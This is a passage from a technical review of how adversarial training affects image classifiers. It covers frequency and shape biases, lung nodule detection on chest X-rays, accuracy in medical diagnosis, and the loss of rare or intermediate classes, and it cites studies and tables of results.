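| Shot noise (random grain) | 67.7% | 92.3% | 82.8% |
| Gaussian blur | 72.7% | 79.1% | 82.1% |
| Contrast reduction | 82.3% | 57.0% | 77.0% |
| Fog | 90.0% | 71.9% | 72.6% |

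Averaged over severity levels, the adversarially trained network is about 5 points behind the ordinary one on contrast, which is less than its 9-point deficit on unaltered images. Its 30-point deficit on contrast occurs only at the most severe level. The noise-trained network is better evidence for the explanation, because it loses less than 3 points on unaltered images but 25 on contrast.

The perturbation budget may also contribute by acting as a threshold. Lower contrast weakens every feature in the image, so features that were well above the budget can fall below it.

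One experiment by Yin and colleagues does not fit the explanation that robustness depends only on which frequencies a network has learned to tolerate. If it were correct, training on low-frequency noise should help with fog. The researchers trained a network on "fog noise", random noise with the same typical strength as fog at every frequency. The network became more robust to low-frequency waves, but its accuracy on real fog fell from 96.1% to 90.9% at the mildest level and from 74.3% to 46.3% at the most severe.

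The high and low ends of the frequency spectrum do not seem to be interchangeable. Images have most of their energy at low frequencies, so a network can learn to ignore high frequencies much more easily than low ones. A frequency spectrum is also an incomplete description of a change to an image. Fog and fog noise have matching spectra, but they look different because their waves line up differently.

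More varied training avoided the trade-off for this kind of damage. AutoAugment, a method that applies a learned mixture of changes to the training images, raised average accuracy on the damaged images from 77% to 86%. Accuracy reached 95% on both contrast and fog, even though the researchers had removed AutoAugment's contrast and brightness changes. The method also slightly improved accuracy on unaltered images. This robustness to everyday damage does not imply robustness to an attacker.

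### Measuring the bias directly

A network that tolerates high-frequency noise might still use high-frequency detail when the image is clean. To test this, Li and colleagues made hybrid images that combine the low frequencies of one picture with the high frequencies of another from a different class. They raised the cutoff frequency between the two and recorded the cutoff at which a network became equally likely to choose either class. A lower value means the network needs less of the low-frequency picture to choose that picture's class.

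In one comparison, an ordinary network crossed over at 0.53 of the highest frequency the image could hold. A network trained to resemble recordings from the mouse visual cortex, which also made it more robust, crossed over at 0.37. The team then tested CIFAR-10 networks built for robustness, including seven trained against attackers, and all of them favoured low frequencies more than ordinary networks did.

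Zhang, Weng and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating Low-Frequency Bias*, removed the high frequencies from test images and gradually restored them. As detail returned, an ordinary network's accuracy on clean images kept improving, while an adversarially trained network's accuracy soon levelled off. This is more direct evidence of lost detail than the heat map, because the restored detail came from the original image rather than from added noise.

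More recent measurements show a shift in the same direction but suggest that "high-frequency" is too simple a label. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Intriguing Frequency Interpretation of Adversarial Robustness for CNNs and ViTs*, applied the same kind of filter to attacked images. For ordinary convolutional networks (networks that slide small filters across the image), accuracy rose to around 40% as the filter let through more detail, then fell to zero as it let through the attack's higher frequencies. Adversarially trained networks showed no such drop, and their remaining weakness began at low and middle frequencies. Vision transformers, a newer design that compares patches across the whole image, were vulnerable at low and middle frequencies even after ordinary training.

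*Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (2026) found a related pattern on ImageNet. An ordinary vision transformer relied less on high frequencies than an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, but more on middle frequencies than an adversarially trained transformer. Image size probably accounts for some of the difference between the two datasets. The finest wave in a 32-pixel CIFAR-10 image has 16 cycles across the picture. That is fairly coarse in a 224-pixel photograph, where the finest wave has 112 cycles.

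### Shape over texture

Robust networks show the same shift in the clues they use, relying more on shape and less on texture. In *The shape and simplicity biases of adversarially robust ImageNet-trained CNNs*, Chen, Agarwal and Nguyen (2020) tested three network designs, each with ordinary training and with adversarial training at an ℓ2 budget of 3. They used pictures in which shape and texture conflict, such as the outline of a cat filled with elephant skin. Of the answers that matched either the shape or the texture, about 25% matched the shape for ordinary networks and about 67% for robust ones.

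They also removed one kind of clue at a time from photographs that both versions of a network had classified correctly. Cutting a picture into squares and shuffling them destroys the overall shape but keeps the texture within each square. ResNet-50, a widely used design, got 58% of the shuffled pictures right after ordinary training and 34% after adversarial training. On plain silhouettes, which have no texture, the ordinary version got 4% right and the adversarially trained version got 22%. The adversarially trained version was therefore better at using outlines and worse at using texture. On the full set of unaltered test photographs, it got 57.9% right, and the ordinary version got 76.1%.

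In AlexNet, an older design, part of the loss happens in the first layer. Robustness training made the filters there smoother, with smaller differences between neighbouring weights, and adding grain to an image hardly changed how rough their output was. If the first layer removes a pattern completely, later layers cannot recover it. This mechanism may not be universal. Averaged over all layers, filters became smoother in two of the three designs but slightly rougher in ResNet-50.

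### Does ignoring detail make a network robust?

Robust networks might favour low frequencies because this protects them, or as a side effect of something else. In *Dissociating spatial frequency reliance from adversarial robustness advantages*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2026) tested this with networks trained to match recordings of human brain activity. These networks resist attacks better than ordinary ones, even without adversarial training. They also rely more on the lowest frequencies and on a middle band of 28–56 cycles per image, which people use to recognise objects. Across these networks and their controls, reliance on the middle band had a rank correlation of 0.98 with gains in robustness.

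A preference for low frequencies explains little of the brain-matched networks' robustness, despite the correlation between the two. The researchers trained new networks to favour particular frequencies by scrambling all the others in 30% or 50% of the training images. Networks trained to favour the middle band were less robust than ordinary ones. Those trained to favour low frequencies were slightly more robust at best, even though their preferences had shifted much further than those of the brain-matched networks. Adversarial training might work differently, since the experiment did not use it.

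Yin and colleagues concluded that attackers can get around defences that compress images to remove fine detail. An ordinary network has weaknesses at nearly every frequency, so an attacker can use the frequencies that remain. Li and colleagues did gain some robustness by blurring images before classification, but keeping too few frequencies lowered accuracy.

If ignoring detail is partly a side effect, a network should be able to recover some detail without losing robustness. Zhang and colleagues built a module to do this, called High-Frequency Feature Disentanglement and Recalibration (HFDR). It sits after a network's first layer and separates that layer's output into high-frequency and low-frequency parts. A small trainable network processes the high-frequency part, and then the module adds the two parts back together. An extra term in the loss penalises the network if the balance between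 the two parts drifts from a set target.

In *Towards Building More Robust Models with Frequency Bias*, Bu, Huang and Cui (2023) did the opposite, using a module that gives more weight to the low frequencies inside the network and so strengthens the existing bias. The table shows both modules added to standard adversarial training, with robust accuracy measured by AutoAttack, a standard set of strong attacks, at an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255.

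| Module | Dataset and network | Clean accuracy, before → after | Robust accuracy, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| HFDR (recovers detail) | CIFAR-10, WideResNet-34-10 | 85.2% → 85.9% | 51.7% → 53.8% |
| HFDR | CIFAR-100, WideResNet-34-10 | 60.9% → 61.9% | 27.9% → 30.3% |
| HFDR | Imagenette, ResNet-18 | 83.8% → 85.4% | 54.7% → 57.6% |
| Frequency bias (suppresses detail) | CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 85.1% → 82.9% | 47.4% → 49.3% |
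| Frequency bias | CIFAR-10, WideResNet-34-10 | 85.3% → 86.0% | 51.4% → 51.9% |

HFDR improved both kinds of accuracy in all three comparisons, so at least some of the neglected detail was usable under attack. But the gains are small. Ordinary networks score about 95% on clean CIFAR-10 images, so HFDR recovered less than a tenth of the clean accuracy lost through adversarial training. The extra trainable layers may also explain some of the improvement. When Zhang and colleagues combined the module with a different form of adversarial training, clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell by 0.7 points, although robust accuracy rose.

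Suppressing detail had mixed results. On the smaller network, it lowered clean accuracy by about two points and raised robust accuracy by about two, while on the larger network it raised both slightly. Bu and colleagues also varied the cutoff. As they removed more high-frequency content, clean accuracy fell from 82.6% to 80.3% and robust accuracy rose from 49.1% to 50.1%. This is what one would expect if the detail contained real but fragile evidence about the label.

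### When fine detail is worth keeping

A network would be better off without fine detail if that detail is mostly noise, or a shortcut that works only within one dataset. Some evidence supports this objection when the task is telling everyday objects apart. Shao and colleagues cite an experiment in which noise outside the middle band of frequencies had little effect on people's ability to recognise objects. *Increasing neural network robustness improves match to macaque V1 eigenspectrum* also reports that the units of robust networks respond to frequencies closer to those preferred in the first visual area of a monkey's cortex than those of other networks do.

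Ignoring detail also helps when the detail is missing or when there are too few training examples. *Frequency Regularization* (2025) studied a common penalty on large weights, which also suppresses high frequencies. Networks trained with it did better on low-resolution images but worse when noise covered the whole spectrum, possibly because they relied on fewer redundant clues. Modas (2022) found in *Robustness and invariance properties of image classifiers* that the insensitivity of robust classifiers helped when training data were scarce, because it prevented overfitting to chance patterns.

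If fine detail is merely a shortcut, networks that ignore it should do better on photographs collected in a different way, where the shortcut no longer works. Liu, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *A Comprehensive Study on Robustness of Image Classification Models*, compared 55 ImageNet models, including transformers, on such photographs and on drawings and artificially altered images. Adversarially trained models relied more on low frequencies and shape, but adversarial training lowered accuracy on most of these datasets. Some of the lost detail may therefore have been useful beyond the original dataset, although adversarial training also changes networks in other ways.

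Models that combine vision and language give a similar result. *Beyond Standard Benchmarks* (2026) compared CLIP, a model that learns to match images with text, with versions trained to resist attacks. The robust versions did worse in most of the tests, which used naturally difficult images and covered classification, marking out objects and answering questions about pictures. Lost detail could be one reason, but the comparison does not separate it from other effects of the training.

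How much the loss matters depends on what distinguishes the classes. An outline is enough to tell a dog from a lorry, and a network that ignores fur will classify blurred photographs more accurately. But ImageNet contains about 150 kinds of four-legged animal, many with similar outlines, and Chen, Agarwal and Nguyen suggest that separating them makes networks more likely to rely on texture. *Err on the Side of Texture* (2024) describes networks trained on images with conflicting shapes and textures so that they would use both. This improved their accuracy as well as their robustness to natural image changes. Fine detail matters most when the coarse structure is the same in every class, as when a small nodule is the only difference between two chest X-rays.

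## Lung nodules on chest X-rays

A chest X-ray flattens the whole chest into one picture, so a nodule a few millimetres wide may appear behind a rib or beside a blood vessel of similar brightness. Most nodules are harmless, but some are early lung cancers. An experiment by Khakzar and colleagues provides the most direct evidence on how adversarial training affects a network's handling of nodules. It measured how well the network located them. There is only indirect evidence on whether an adversarially trained network also misses more nodules.

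### The experiment

Khakzar and colleagues used a public collection from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which contains 112,120 frontal X-rays from 30,805 patients. Each image has a yes-or-no label for each of 14 findings. They kept 25,596 images for testing, and 880 of these also have boxes drawn around at least one finding. The boxes cover eight of the 14 findings.

Nodules are tiny at the resolution the network used. Radiologists drew boxes on 3,543 images from the same collection, and *Frozen Foundation-Model Embeddings Discard Small-Lesion Signal in Chest Radiography* (Muthyala, Yin and colleagues, 2026) reports that the median nodule box is about 45 by 45 pixels in a 1,024 by 1,024 image. Khakzar and colleagues used 224 by 224 images, in which a nodule that size is about 10 pixels wide.

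A standard DenseNet-121, a convolutional network, reduces a 224-pixel image to a grid of 7 by 7 cells, each covering 32 by 32 pixels. A typical nodule would fill a tenth of a cell. Khakzar and colleagues therefore removed the last two of the network's four blocks, which left a grid of 28 by 28 cells, each covering 8 by 8 pixels.

They trained this network in the ordinary way until it stopped improving, then continued with adversarial training, altering half of the images in each pass through the data. Each alteration used a single gradient step and could change any pixel by at most 0.005 (an ℓ∞ limit). If brightness runs from 0 to 1, that is slightly more than one of the 255 steps in an ordinary greyscale image.

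To find out where the network located a disease, they computed a class activation map, a heat map that shows how much each cell of the final grid adds to the score for that disease. They enlarged the map to the size of the image and kept the area above a threshold, which they tuned separately for each finding. They then divided the overlap between this area and the radiologist's box by the total area the two cover. They counted a finding as correctly located if this ratio, called intersection over union, exceeded a set level, and they repeated the test at several levels.

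After adversarial training, localisation improved for enlarged hearts, pneumonia and infiltration (a hazy patch in the lung) but got worse for nodules. It was about the same or slightly better for the other four findings. One of those four was mass, the term for a nodule more than 3 cm across, so localisation got worse for small spots but not for large ones.

This is a single result at a single perturbation budget. The researchers chose 0.005 because it made another kind of heat map look clearer, not for its effect on any disease. The 880 images cover eight findings, so each finding has only a hundred or so boxes. The researchers also don't describe a control network given the same extra training on unaltered images, so some of the change may come from longer training. For larger budgets, they show only pictures of one X-ray with a mass, in which the highlighted area shrank towards the most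 prominent feature as the budget rose. This is consistent with a larger budget removing weaker clues, but one X-ray of a large finding is little evidence about nodules.

### A heat map is not a diagnosis

A network can correctly report a nodule while its heat map highlights the wrong place, or highlight the right place and still give the nodule a low probability. In Khakzar and colleagues' comparison, an earlier network, CheXNet, had the best classification scores and the worst localisation. Their written results compare the robust and ordinary networks only on localisation, so they do not show that the robust one missed more nodules.

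The same location error also lowers intersection over union much more for small findings. Suppose a network highlights a region of the right size, but three pixels too far right and three too low. The ratio is 0.32 for a nodule 10 pixels wide and 0.89 for a heart 100 pixels wide. A slight blurring or shift of the heat map could therefore turn many correct nodule locations into errors and leave the heart's score almost unchanged.

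Even without robustness training, heat maps match radiologists' outlines worst when a finding is small or has a complicated shape, partly because most methods stretch a coarse grid over the whole X-ray. The shortened network reduced this problem by using a finer grid. Before adversarial training, it located nodules better than another network that had been trained with radiologists' boxes. Adversarial training therefore reduced nodule localisation from an unusually high level, and may have undone some of the benefit of the finer grid.

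### Why nodules?

An ℓ∞ budget weakens large and small features of the same contrast equally, so nodule size alone does not explain the drop. For a nodule with a contrast of 0.1, a budget of 0.005 removes only a tenth of the signal, which should hardly affect a classifier that can locate the nodule. Several other causes are possible, and each would produce a different pattern.

| Possible cause | Pattern it predicts |
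|---|---|
| Many nodules are too faint | The loss depends on contrast, and large faint nodules suffer too |
| A nodule has few pixels, so the network has little evidence to spare | The loss shrinks if the nodule is either larger or brighter |
| The network uses less fine detail | Nodules with sharp edges lose more than blurred ones of equal size and contrast |
| The heat map becomes less precise | Localisation gets worse but recall does not |
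| The network trained for longer | The same extra training on clean images has the same effect |

An experiment could separate these causes by adding artificial nodules to healthy X-rays and varying their width, contrast and sharpness independently. Researchers would train identical networks without an attack, with several ℓ∞ budgets, and with several ℓ2 budgets. The ℓ2 budgets should penalise small nodules more. They would then measure localisation and also recall at a fixed false-alarm rate. If recall fell, they could retrain only the last layer to test whether the network still represented the nodules.

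Two papers already contain the parts of such an experiment. *Investigation of adversarial robust training* tested how well robustly trained networks detect a known signal against randomly varying backgrounds. *No Surprises* (2020) used adversarial attacks to train a nodule detector for CT scans, which are three-dimensional X-ray images.

### Do robust networks diagnose less accurately?

Studies of other medical images compare diagnoses directly, and they disagree about how much adversarial training worsens them. One suggests that part of the harm is avoidable. Most convolutional networks contain batch normalisation layers, which rescale the network's internal numbers using their average and spread across a batch of images. Attacked images can have a different average and spread from clean ones, so one set of scaling values may suit neither. In *Advancing diagnostic performance and clinical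 usability of neural networks via adversarial training*, Han, Nebelung and colleagues (2021) gave a network two sets of scaling values, one for clean images and one for attacked images, and shared all the other weights between them.

They trained on 191,027 chest X-rays, again with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.005 but with ten attack steps instead of one. They also used two smaller datasets, one of knee MRI scans and one of lung cancer CT images. They measured AUC, the probability that a network gives a randomly chosen image with the disease a higher score than one without it. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing. Adversarial training with one set of scaling values significantly lowered AUC on the smaller datasets. With two sets, AUC did not differ significantly from ordinary training on any of the three datasets.

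The finding of "no significant difference" doesn't rule out a moderate loss of performance, because the main X-ray test had only 202 images and the researchers counted a difference as significant only if p was below 0.001. In a second test, on 22,433 X-rays from the NIH collection, the network with two sets came close to the ordinary one but was slightly worse on enlarged hearts, fluid in the lungs and partly collapsed lungs. In the main test, the adversarially trained networks were less accurate and less stable on pneumonia. Han and colleagues suggest that this was because only 2.4% of the images showed it. Khakzar and colleagues had found better localisation of pneumonia after adversarial training, which is another reason not to treat localisation as a substitute for diagnosis.

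The study also doesn't settle what happens to nodules. Han and colleagues describe no X-ray results for them. The CT images did show lung cancers, but the researchers had already cropped each image around the cancer, so the network never had to find a small spot in a whole chest.

The two sets of scaling values may also avoid the conflict between accuracy and robustness without resolving it. Han and colleagues attribute the network's accuracy to the values for clean images and its robustness to the values for attacked ones. A hospital would have to choose a set without knowing whether someone had tampered with the image. Still, the shared layers evidently kept the information needed for an accurate diagnosis, which suggests that robustness training doesn't have to erase it if clean images have their own scaling values.

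Han and colleagues also asked six radiologists to rate saliency maps, which show how strongly each pixel affects the loss. Each radiologist rated maps for 100 images per dataset on a scale from 0 (no relation to the disease) to 5 (points clearly to the disease).

| Average rating | Ordinary training | Adversarial, one set | Adversarial, two sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays | 0.57 | 2.20 | 2.69 |
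| Knee MRI | 0.49 | 0.74 | 2.17 |
| CT of lung cancer | 0.47 | 2.32 | 2.50 |

The improvement is large, and random noise alone does not explain it. In a separate check on X-rays, one radiologist's ratings averaged 1.14 and 1.35 for networks trained on two levels of random noise, and 2.14 for an adversarially trained network. But even the best average in the table is below 3, the rating for a definite but partial match. Han and colleagues leave open whether such maps help doctors make better diagnoses.

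Another study, *Robust and Interpretable COVID-19 Diagnosis on Chest X-ray Images using Adversarial Training*, found little loss of accuracy in detecting COVID-19. Yang, Bennett and Duncan (2023) adversarially trained six networks, with a perturbation budget of 0.02, to sort X-rays into COVID-19, other pneumonia and normal. Accuracy on clean images changed by between −1.9 and +1.1 percentage points. For the most accurate network, it fell from 97.0% to 96.2%, while accuracy on attacked images rose from 64.6% to 95.0%.

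The figure for attacked images is probably too optimistic, because Yang and colleagues tested with the same single-step attack they had trained on. One robust network even scored slightly higher on attacked images than on clean ones. The result on clean images is more relevant to nodules, but COVID-19 and pneumonia usually cloud much larger areas of the lung than nodules do. The researchers also judged by eye that the robust networks' heat maps focused more on the lungs and less on medical devices and text printed on the X-ray. Printed text is a small feature that a network should ignore, so losing sensitivity to small features isn't always harmful.

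The best evidence that adversarial training can preserve a model's ability to detect small, faint objects comes from CT. *Adversarial robustness of a U-Net-based model observer for CT protocol optimization* (Balli, Stendardo and colleagues, 2026) studied a network that stands in for human readers when engineers decide how much radiation a scan needs. The study used 30,000 images of a plastic block, some with a faint cylinder 3 to 7 mm wide. The network had to predict how confident a person would be that a cylinder was present, and where that person would think it was.

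Before adversarial training, a strong attack changed the network's confidence rating in 52% of cases, compared with 7% afterwards. The network's performance at detecting and locating the cylinders did not change significantly and stayed close to human performance. The cylinders were as small as many nodules, so adversarial training does not inevitably make a network miss small, faint objects. But they lay in plain plastic, without ribs or blood vessels that the network could mistake for cylinders, and each image showed at most one. Balli and colleagues also report performance by radiation dose instead of cylinder size, so they could have missed a loss limited to the 3 mm cylinders.

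Other researchers found larger losses. *On the role of deep learning model complexity in adversarial robustness* (Rodriguez, Nayak and colleagues, 2022) trained several networks on chest X-rays, skin photographs and retinal scans. *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images* (Mouton, Rabe and colleagues, 2026) found losses of 2 to 12 points across five kinds of medical image, using an ℓ∞ budget of 4/255. But the loss was small in *Longitudinal Mammogram Exam-based Breast Cancer Diagnosis Models* (2024). The table gives results on clean images.

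| Study | Images | Ordinary training | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues | Chest X-rays, best network | 97.0% | 96.2% |
| Rodriguez and colleagues | Chest X-rays, ResNet-50 | 96.9% | 89.9% |
| Rodriguez and colleagues | Retinal scans, ResNet-32 | 95.1% | 62.8% |
| Mouton and colleagues | Tissue slides | 88.6% | 76.1% |
| Mouton and colleagues | Retinal scans | 82.9% | 72.6% |
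| *Longitudinal Mammogram Exam-based Breast Cancer Diagnosis Models* | Mammograms | AUC 0.704 | AUC 0.685 |

The budgets, attacks and tasks all differ, so the rows can't be used to rank the methods, but they do show that adversarial training can have drawbacks in medicine. Mouton and colleagues also found that when they damaged the test images with blur, noise or changes in contrast, the adversarially trained networks did better on four of the five datasets, all except chest X-rays of pneumonia. Accuracy on retinal scans rose from 27.7% to 60.9%. The study's images were only 32 pixels wide, though, so a typical nodule would be less than two pixels across.

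Conclusions from one collection of X-rays may not hold for another. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Chest X-ray Classification*, Ghamizi, Cordy and colleagues (2023) reviewed 16 papers on attacks against chest X-ray classifiers. Every paper used a single dataset, and only two tested strong defences. They also attacked ordinary networks that had the same design but were trained on different collections. The network trained on the NIH collection kept 13.8% accuracy under attack, and the one trained on the X-rays that Han and colleagues used kept 1.6%.

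### Small lesions without robustness training

If a robust network misses small nodules, the cause may be its design rather than its training. Muthyala and colleagues tested five vision transformers that had received no robustness training. A vision transformer computes a list of numbers for each patch of an image, plus one summary of the whole image. Hospitals and researchers often leave the network unchanged and train only a simple classifier on the summary.

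With one network, RAD-DINO, this classifier had an AUC of 0.854 for larger nodules but only 0.611 for smaller ones. Across the five networks and three kinds of lesion (nodules, masses and calcium deposits), it did worse on small lesions in 14 of 15 comparisons. When Muthyala and colleagues used only the patches that overlapped the radiologist's box, the AUC for nodules was between 0.90 and 0.96. The networks therefore represented the nodules, but the summary lost most of the signal. A working system would not have the radiologist's box, so it would first have to find the right patches.

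Nodule size had a less consistent effect in other tests. In a second test, which compared boxed lesions with random areas of other X-rays, the summaries of three of the five networks gave slightly better results for small nodules than for large ones. *RNNet-MST* (2026) found almost no difference in recall with an ordinary ResNet-50, which detected 80.7% of nodules with boxes under 70 by 70 pixels and 81.1% of all nodules. A modified network that combined information at several scales detected 93.0% of the small ones.

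Low recall for small nodules therefore occurs in some ordinary networks as well as robust ones, but not in all networks. To measure the effect of adversarial training, researchers need to compare each robust network with an ordinary one of the same design, on nodules of the same size.

### How an average can hide a missed cancer

Many studies of chest X-rays report an average over all diseases. *A Thorough Comparison Study on Adversarial Attacks and Defenses* (2020), for example, describes how average AUC falls as the perturbations grow. If adversarial training lowered the AUC for nodules by 0.10 and raised it by 0.01 for each of the other 13 findings in the NIH collection, the average would rise by 0.002. The robust network would appear slightly better overall despite being much worse at detecting nodules.

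Muthyala and colleagues showed that such scores can be a poor measure of how well a network detects small features. They added small blurred or faint patterns to X-rays and measured how well the five networks could still detect enlarged hearts, fluid in the lungs and lung lesions. The average change in AUC was at most 0.0013 for any network. Enlarged hearts are diagnosed by the heart's size and fluid in the lungs by a widespread pattern, while the label for lung lesions covers nodules and masses of every size. A network could therefore score well on all three without detecting small nodules.

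Reporting nodules separately helps, but an average over all sizes can still hide a drop in recall on the smallest. In *Lung nodule detection using a multi-scale convolutional neural network* (2025), an ordinary detector found 95.8% of 1,186 nodules on CT scans. Half of the 50 it missed were among the 270 nodules that measured 3–5 mm. If robustness training lowered recall by ten points in this group alone, the detector would miss 27 more nodules. That would roughly double the number of small nodules it missed but lower overall recall by only 2.3 points.

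Small nodules matter because early lung cancer can appear as a nodule only 4 to 8 mm wide. *Impact of Artificial Intelligence Assistance on Radiologist Performance* (2026) combined three studies of CT scans and found that computer assistance raised radiologists' recall for small nodules by about 16 percentage points (95% confidence interval 7 to 25). The estimate is rough because the three studies defined "small" differently. A detector that had lost its sensitivity to small nodules could not provide this benefit.

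## Rare classes and minority groups

A robust model can stop recognising a class because the class is rare, even if its features are large and clear. Errors on a rare class add little to the average loss. When an attacker makes cases near the boundary between two classes hard to classify, a model can often lower its average loss by moving the boundary so that it predicts the rarer class less often. Dobriban and colleagues worked out how far the boundary moves.

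### Two classes of unequal size

In the model of two overlapping classes with averages at +μ and −μ, an ℓ2 budget smaller than ‖μ‖ does not move the best boundary if the classes are equally common. If one class is rarer, even an ordinary classifier requires stronger evidence to predict it, just as a doctor needs stronger evidence to diagnose a rare disease than a common one. The extra evidence required depends on the log-odds of the class sizes, q = ln(majority share / minority share).

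Dobriban and colleagues proved that the best robust classifier is the ordinary classifier for a more unequal pair of classes:

effective log-odds = q / (1 − ε/‖μ‖)

An attack brings the two averages closer together, so each measurement provides less evidence about the class, and the class sizes count for more.

Take ‖μ‖ = 1 and a minority class with 20% of the cases. The odds are 4 to 1, and q is 1.39. A budget of 0.5 doubles q, which squares the odds to 16 to 1. A budget of 0.8 multiplies q by five, which makes the odds 1,024 to 1. The classifier then treats a fifth of the cases as if they were about a thousandth. On clean data, the formula gives these results:

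| Budget ε | Effective odds | Minority recall | Majority recall | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 to 1 | 62% | 95% | 89% |
| 0.5 | 16 to 1 | 35% | 99% | 86% |
| 0.8 | 1,024 to 1 | 0.7% | over 99.9% | 80% |

In the last row, the classifier misses almost the whole minority class. Overall accuracy has fallen by only nine points, to 80%, which a classifier would score by always predicting the majority class.

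This is the right solution by the standard of the training objective. An attacker with a budget of 0.5 can reduce the ordinary classifier's accuracy to 79%, which is worse than always giving the majority answer, while the robust classifier keeps 81%. A larger network or more data would not change the result, as with equally common classes.

However, moving the threshold would help, because in this model the budget shifts the boundary without changing how the classifier ranks cases by how likely they are to be in the minority. The information is still there but unused. Giving both classes equal weight during training also works, because it sets q to zero. Clean recall is then 84% for both classes at any budget below 1, but with a budget of 0.5, robust accuracy over all cases falls from 81% to 69%.

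Some common measures, such as AUC, would not reveal the problem. AUC depends only on how the classifier ranks cases, so in this model it stays the same however many minority cases the classifier misses. A shifted boundary therefore cannot explain a fall in AUC. If pneumonia's rarity caused Han and colleagues' adversarially trained networks to do worse on it, it must have done so in some other way, for example by giving the networks too few examples from which to learn robust features.

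Unequal classes normally make a task easier, because a classifier can score well by favouring the majority. *The Interplay between Distribution Parameters and the Accuracy-Robustness Tradeoff in Classification* (Mousavi Hosseini, Abouei and Rohban, 2021) proves that robustness can reverse this. With a single feature, this happens when the budget exceeds half of ‖μ‖. The table shows overall accuracy on clean data, calculated from the formula above with ‖μ‖ = 1 and a budget of 0.8.

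| Minority share | Ordinary classifier | Robust classifier |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 84% | 84% |
| 30% | 86% | 74% |
| 20% | 89% | 80% |
| 10% | 93% | 90% |

A mild class imbalance can lower a robust classifier's overall accuracy more than a severe one. When the minority class makes up 30% of the data, the classifier finds only 13% of that class, and the class is large enough for those errors to lower overall accuracy. At 10%, the classifier misses nearly the whole class, but overall accuracy looks high again because the class is so small.

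These formulas describe overlapping classes, but some image classes may not overlap. Mousavi Hosseini and colleagues cite evidence that the classes in common image benchmarks lie far enough apart for one classifier to be both accurate and robust. They also show that, when classes are equally common, a small ℓ∞ budget need not reduce clean accuracy much, because the worst-case loss of accuracy grows with the square of ε. If trained networks lose more than that, the training method may be the cause. The formulas probably fit classes that are hard to tell apart, such as scans with and without a faint lung nodule, better than distinct ones such as lorries and frogs.

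### A class in the middle

With three classes, a robust classifier can lose a class suddenly. The example with 35%, 30% and 35% of the cases, in which the robust classifier drops the middle class, is one case of a more general result. Dobriban and colleagues studied classifiers that cut the line of classes at two points and predict the middle class between them. In the best such classifier, the two cuts either coincide, which leaves no middle region, or lie more than 2ε apart.

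If the region were narrower, an attacker could push every case out of it. The region would then contribute no correct answers under attack, but the attacker could still cause errors by pushing cases from the two outer classes into it. Removing the region would therefore lower the robust error.

The change is abrupt. If neighbouring averages are two standard deviations apart, the best classifier finds 64% of the middle class in clean data with no budget, 62% with a budget of 0.35, and none with a budget just above 0.35. Dropping the class hardly changes robust accuracy at that point, but it lowers clean accuracy from 79% to 68%.

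The budget at which this happens depends heavily on class size. The next table uses the same spacing and divides the remaining cases equally between the outer classes.

| Middle class's share | Clean recall with no budget | Clean recall just before the class disappears | Budget at which it disappears |
|---|---|---|---|
| 33% | 68% | 68% | 0.41 |
| 30% | 64% | 62% | 0.35 |
| 20% | 49% | 43% | 0.20 |
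| 10% | 20% | 17% | 0.04 |

A budget of 0.04 is small compared with the distance of 2 between neighbouring averages, but it is enough to remove a class that makes up a tenth of the cases. A developer who tried a few budgets could easily find almost no harm at one and the class completely lost at the next.

The first row shows that a class can disappear even when it isn't rare. All three classes are equally common in that row, but the middle one has a neighbour on each side, so an attacker can push its cases across either boundary. Rarity and resemblance to other classes are separate causes, and most experiments on real images have tested only resemblance.

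### Gaps between equally common classes

CIFAR-10 has 5,000 training images for each of its ten classes, and CIFAR-100 has 500 for each of its hundred. No class in either is rare, but adversarial training affects some classes much more than others. In *Towards Class-wise Fair Adversarial Training via Anti-Bias Soft Label Distillation*, Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained the same network architecture on both datasets, with and without attacks. The table gives accuracy on clean images.

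| Training | CIFAR-10, all classes | CIFAR-10, worst class | CIFAR-100, all classes | CIFAR-100, worst tenth of classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.6% | 86.3% | 75.2% | 53.8% |
| Adversarial | 84.0% | 63.9% | 57.2% | 29.3% |

On CIFAR-10, average accuracy fell by about 11 points, and accuracy on the worst class fell by 22. Under a strong attack, the adversarially trained network scored 46.4% on average but only 16.8% on its worst class. On CIFAR-100, it scored 21.8% on average and 2.3% on the worst tenth of classes.

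A 2021 study by Benz and colleagues also found that robust accuracy differed by more than 30 points between classes, according to *GF-Score* (Shah, Visavadiya and Padala, 2026). Shah and colleagues examined 17 robust CIFAR-10 networks that other teams had trained in various ways. For each class, they calculated an average lower bound on the ℓ2 change an attacker would need to alter the network's answer. Cats had the lowest bound in 13 networks and dogs in the other four. Cars had the highest in ten.

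Such a consistent order suggests that the cause is mainly what the images look like. Cats and dogs resemble each other, while few other classes look like a car. This fits the three-class model, in which the class with the closest neighbours loses accuracy first. If resemblance is the cause, adding more cat pictures would not necessarily help.

Whether more robust networks are also more unequal across classes depends on how inequality is measured. Shah and colleagues found that the difference between the best and worst class tends to grow as average robustness rises. In one of their networks, the average bound was 0.526 and the difference was 0.319, while in a less robust network the figures were 0.126 and 0.234. The more robust network had the larger difference, but it was about 0.6 times the average, compared with almost twice the average in the other. Its worst class was also far better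 protected, with a bound of 0.335 against 0.024. On ImageNet, relative inequality fell steadily across five networks as robustness rose, although in two of them the bound for at least one class was zero to three decimal places.

These bounds measure protection against attacks, not recall on clean images, and the comparison included only robust networks. Zhao and colleagues' results are therefore better evidence that adversarial training itself makes a network worse at recognising particular classes.

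### Hard examples within a class

A class can also contain unusual examples, such as a cat photographed from behind. *Regularizing Hard Examples Improves Adversarial Robustness* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2026) ranked the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images by how often networks got them wrong during training, then trained new networks on only the 10,000 easiest or the 10,000 hardest.

| Training images | Ordinary training, clean accuracy | Adversarial training, clean accuracy | Adversarial training, robust accuracy |
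|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 easiest | 78.5% | 61.6% | 39.6% |
| 10,000 hardest | 77.6% | 19.9% | 8.7% |

An ordinary network learned about as much from the hard images as from the easy ones, but an adversarially trained network learned almost nothing from the hard ones, and its robust accuracy was below the 10% it would get by guessing. So the hard images contain useful evidence about the classes, but an attack removes most of it.

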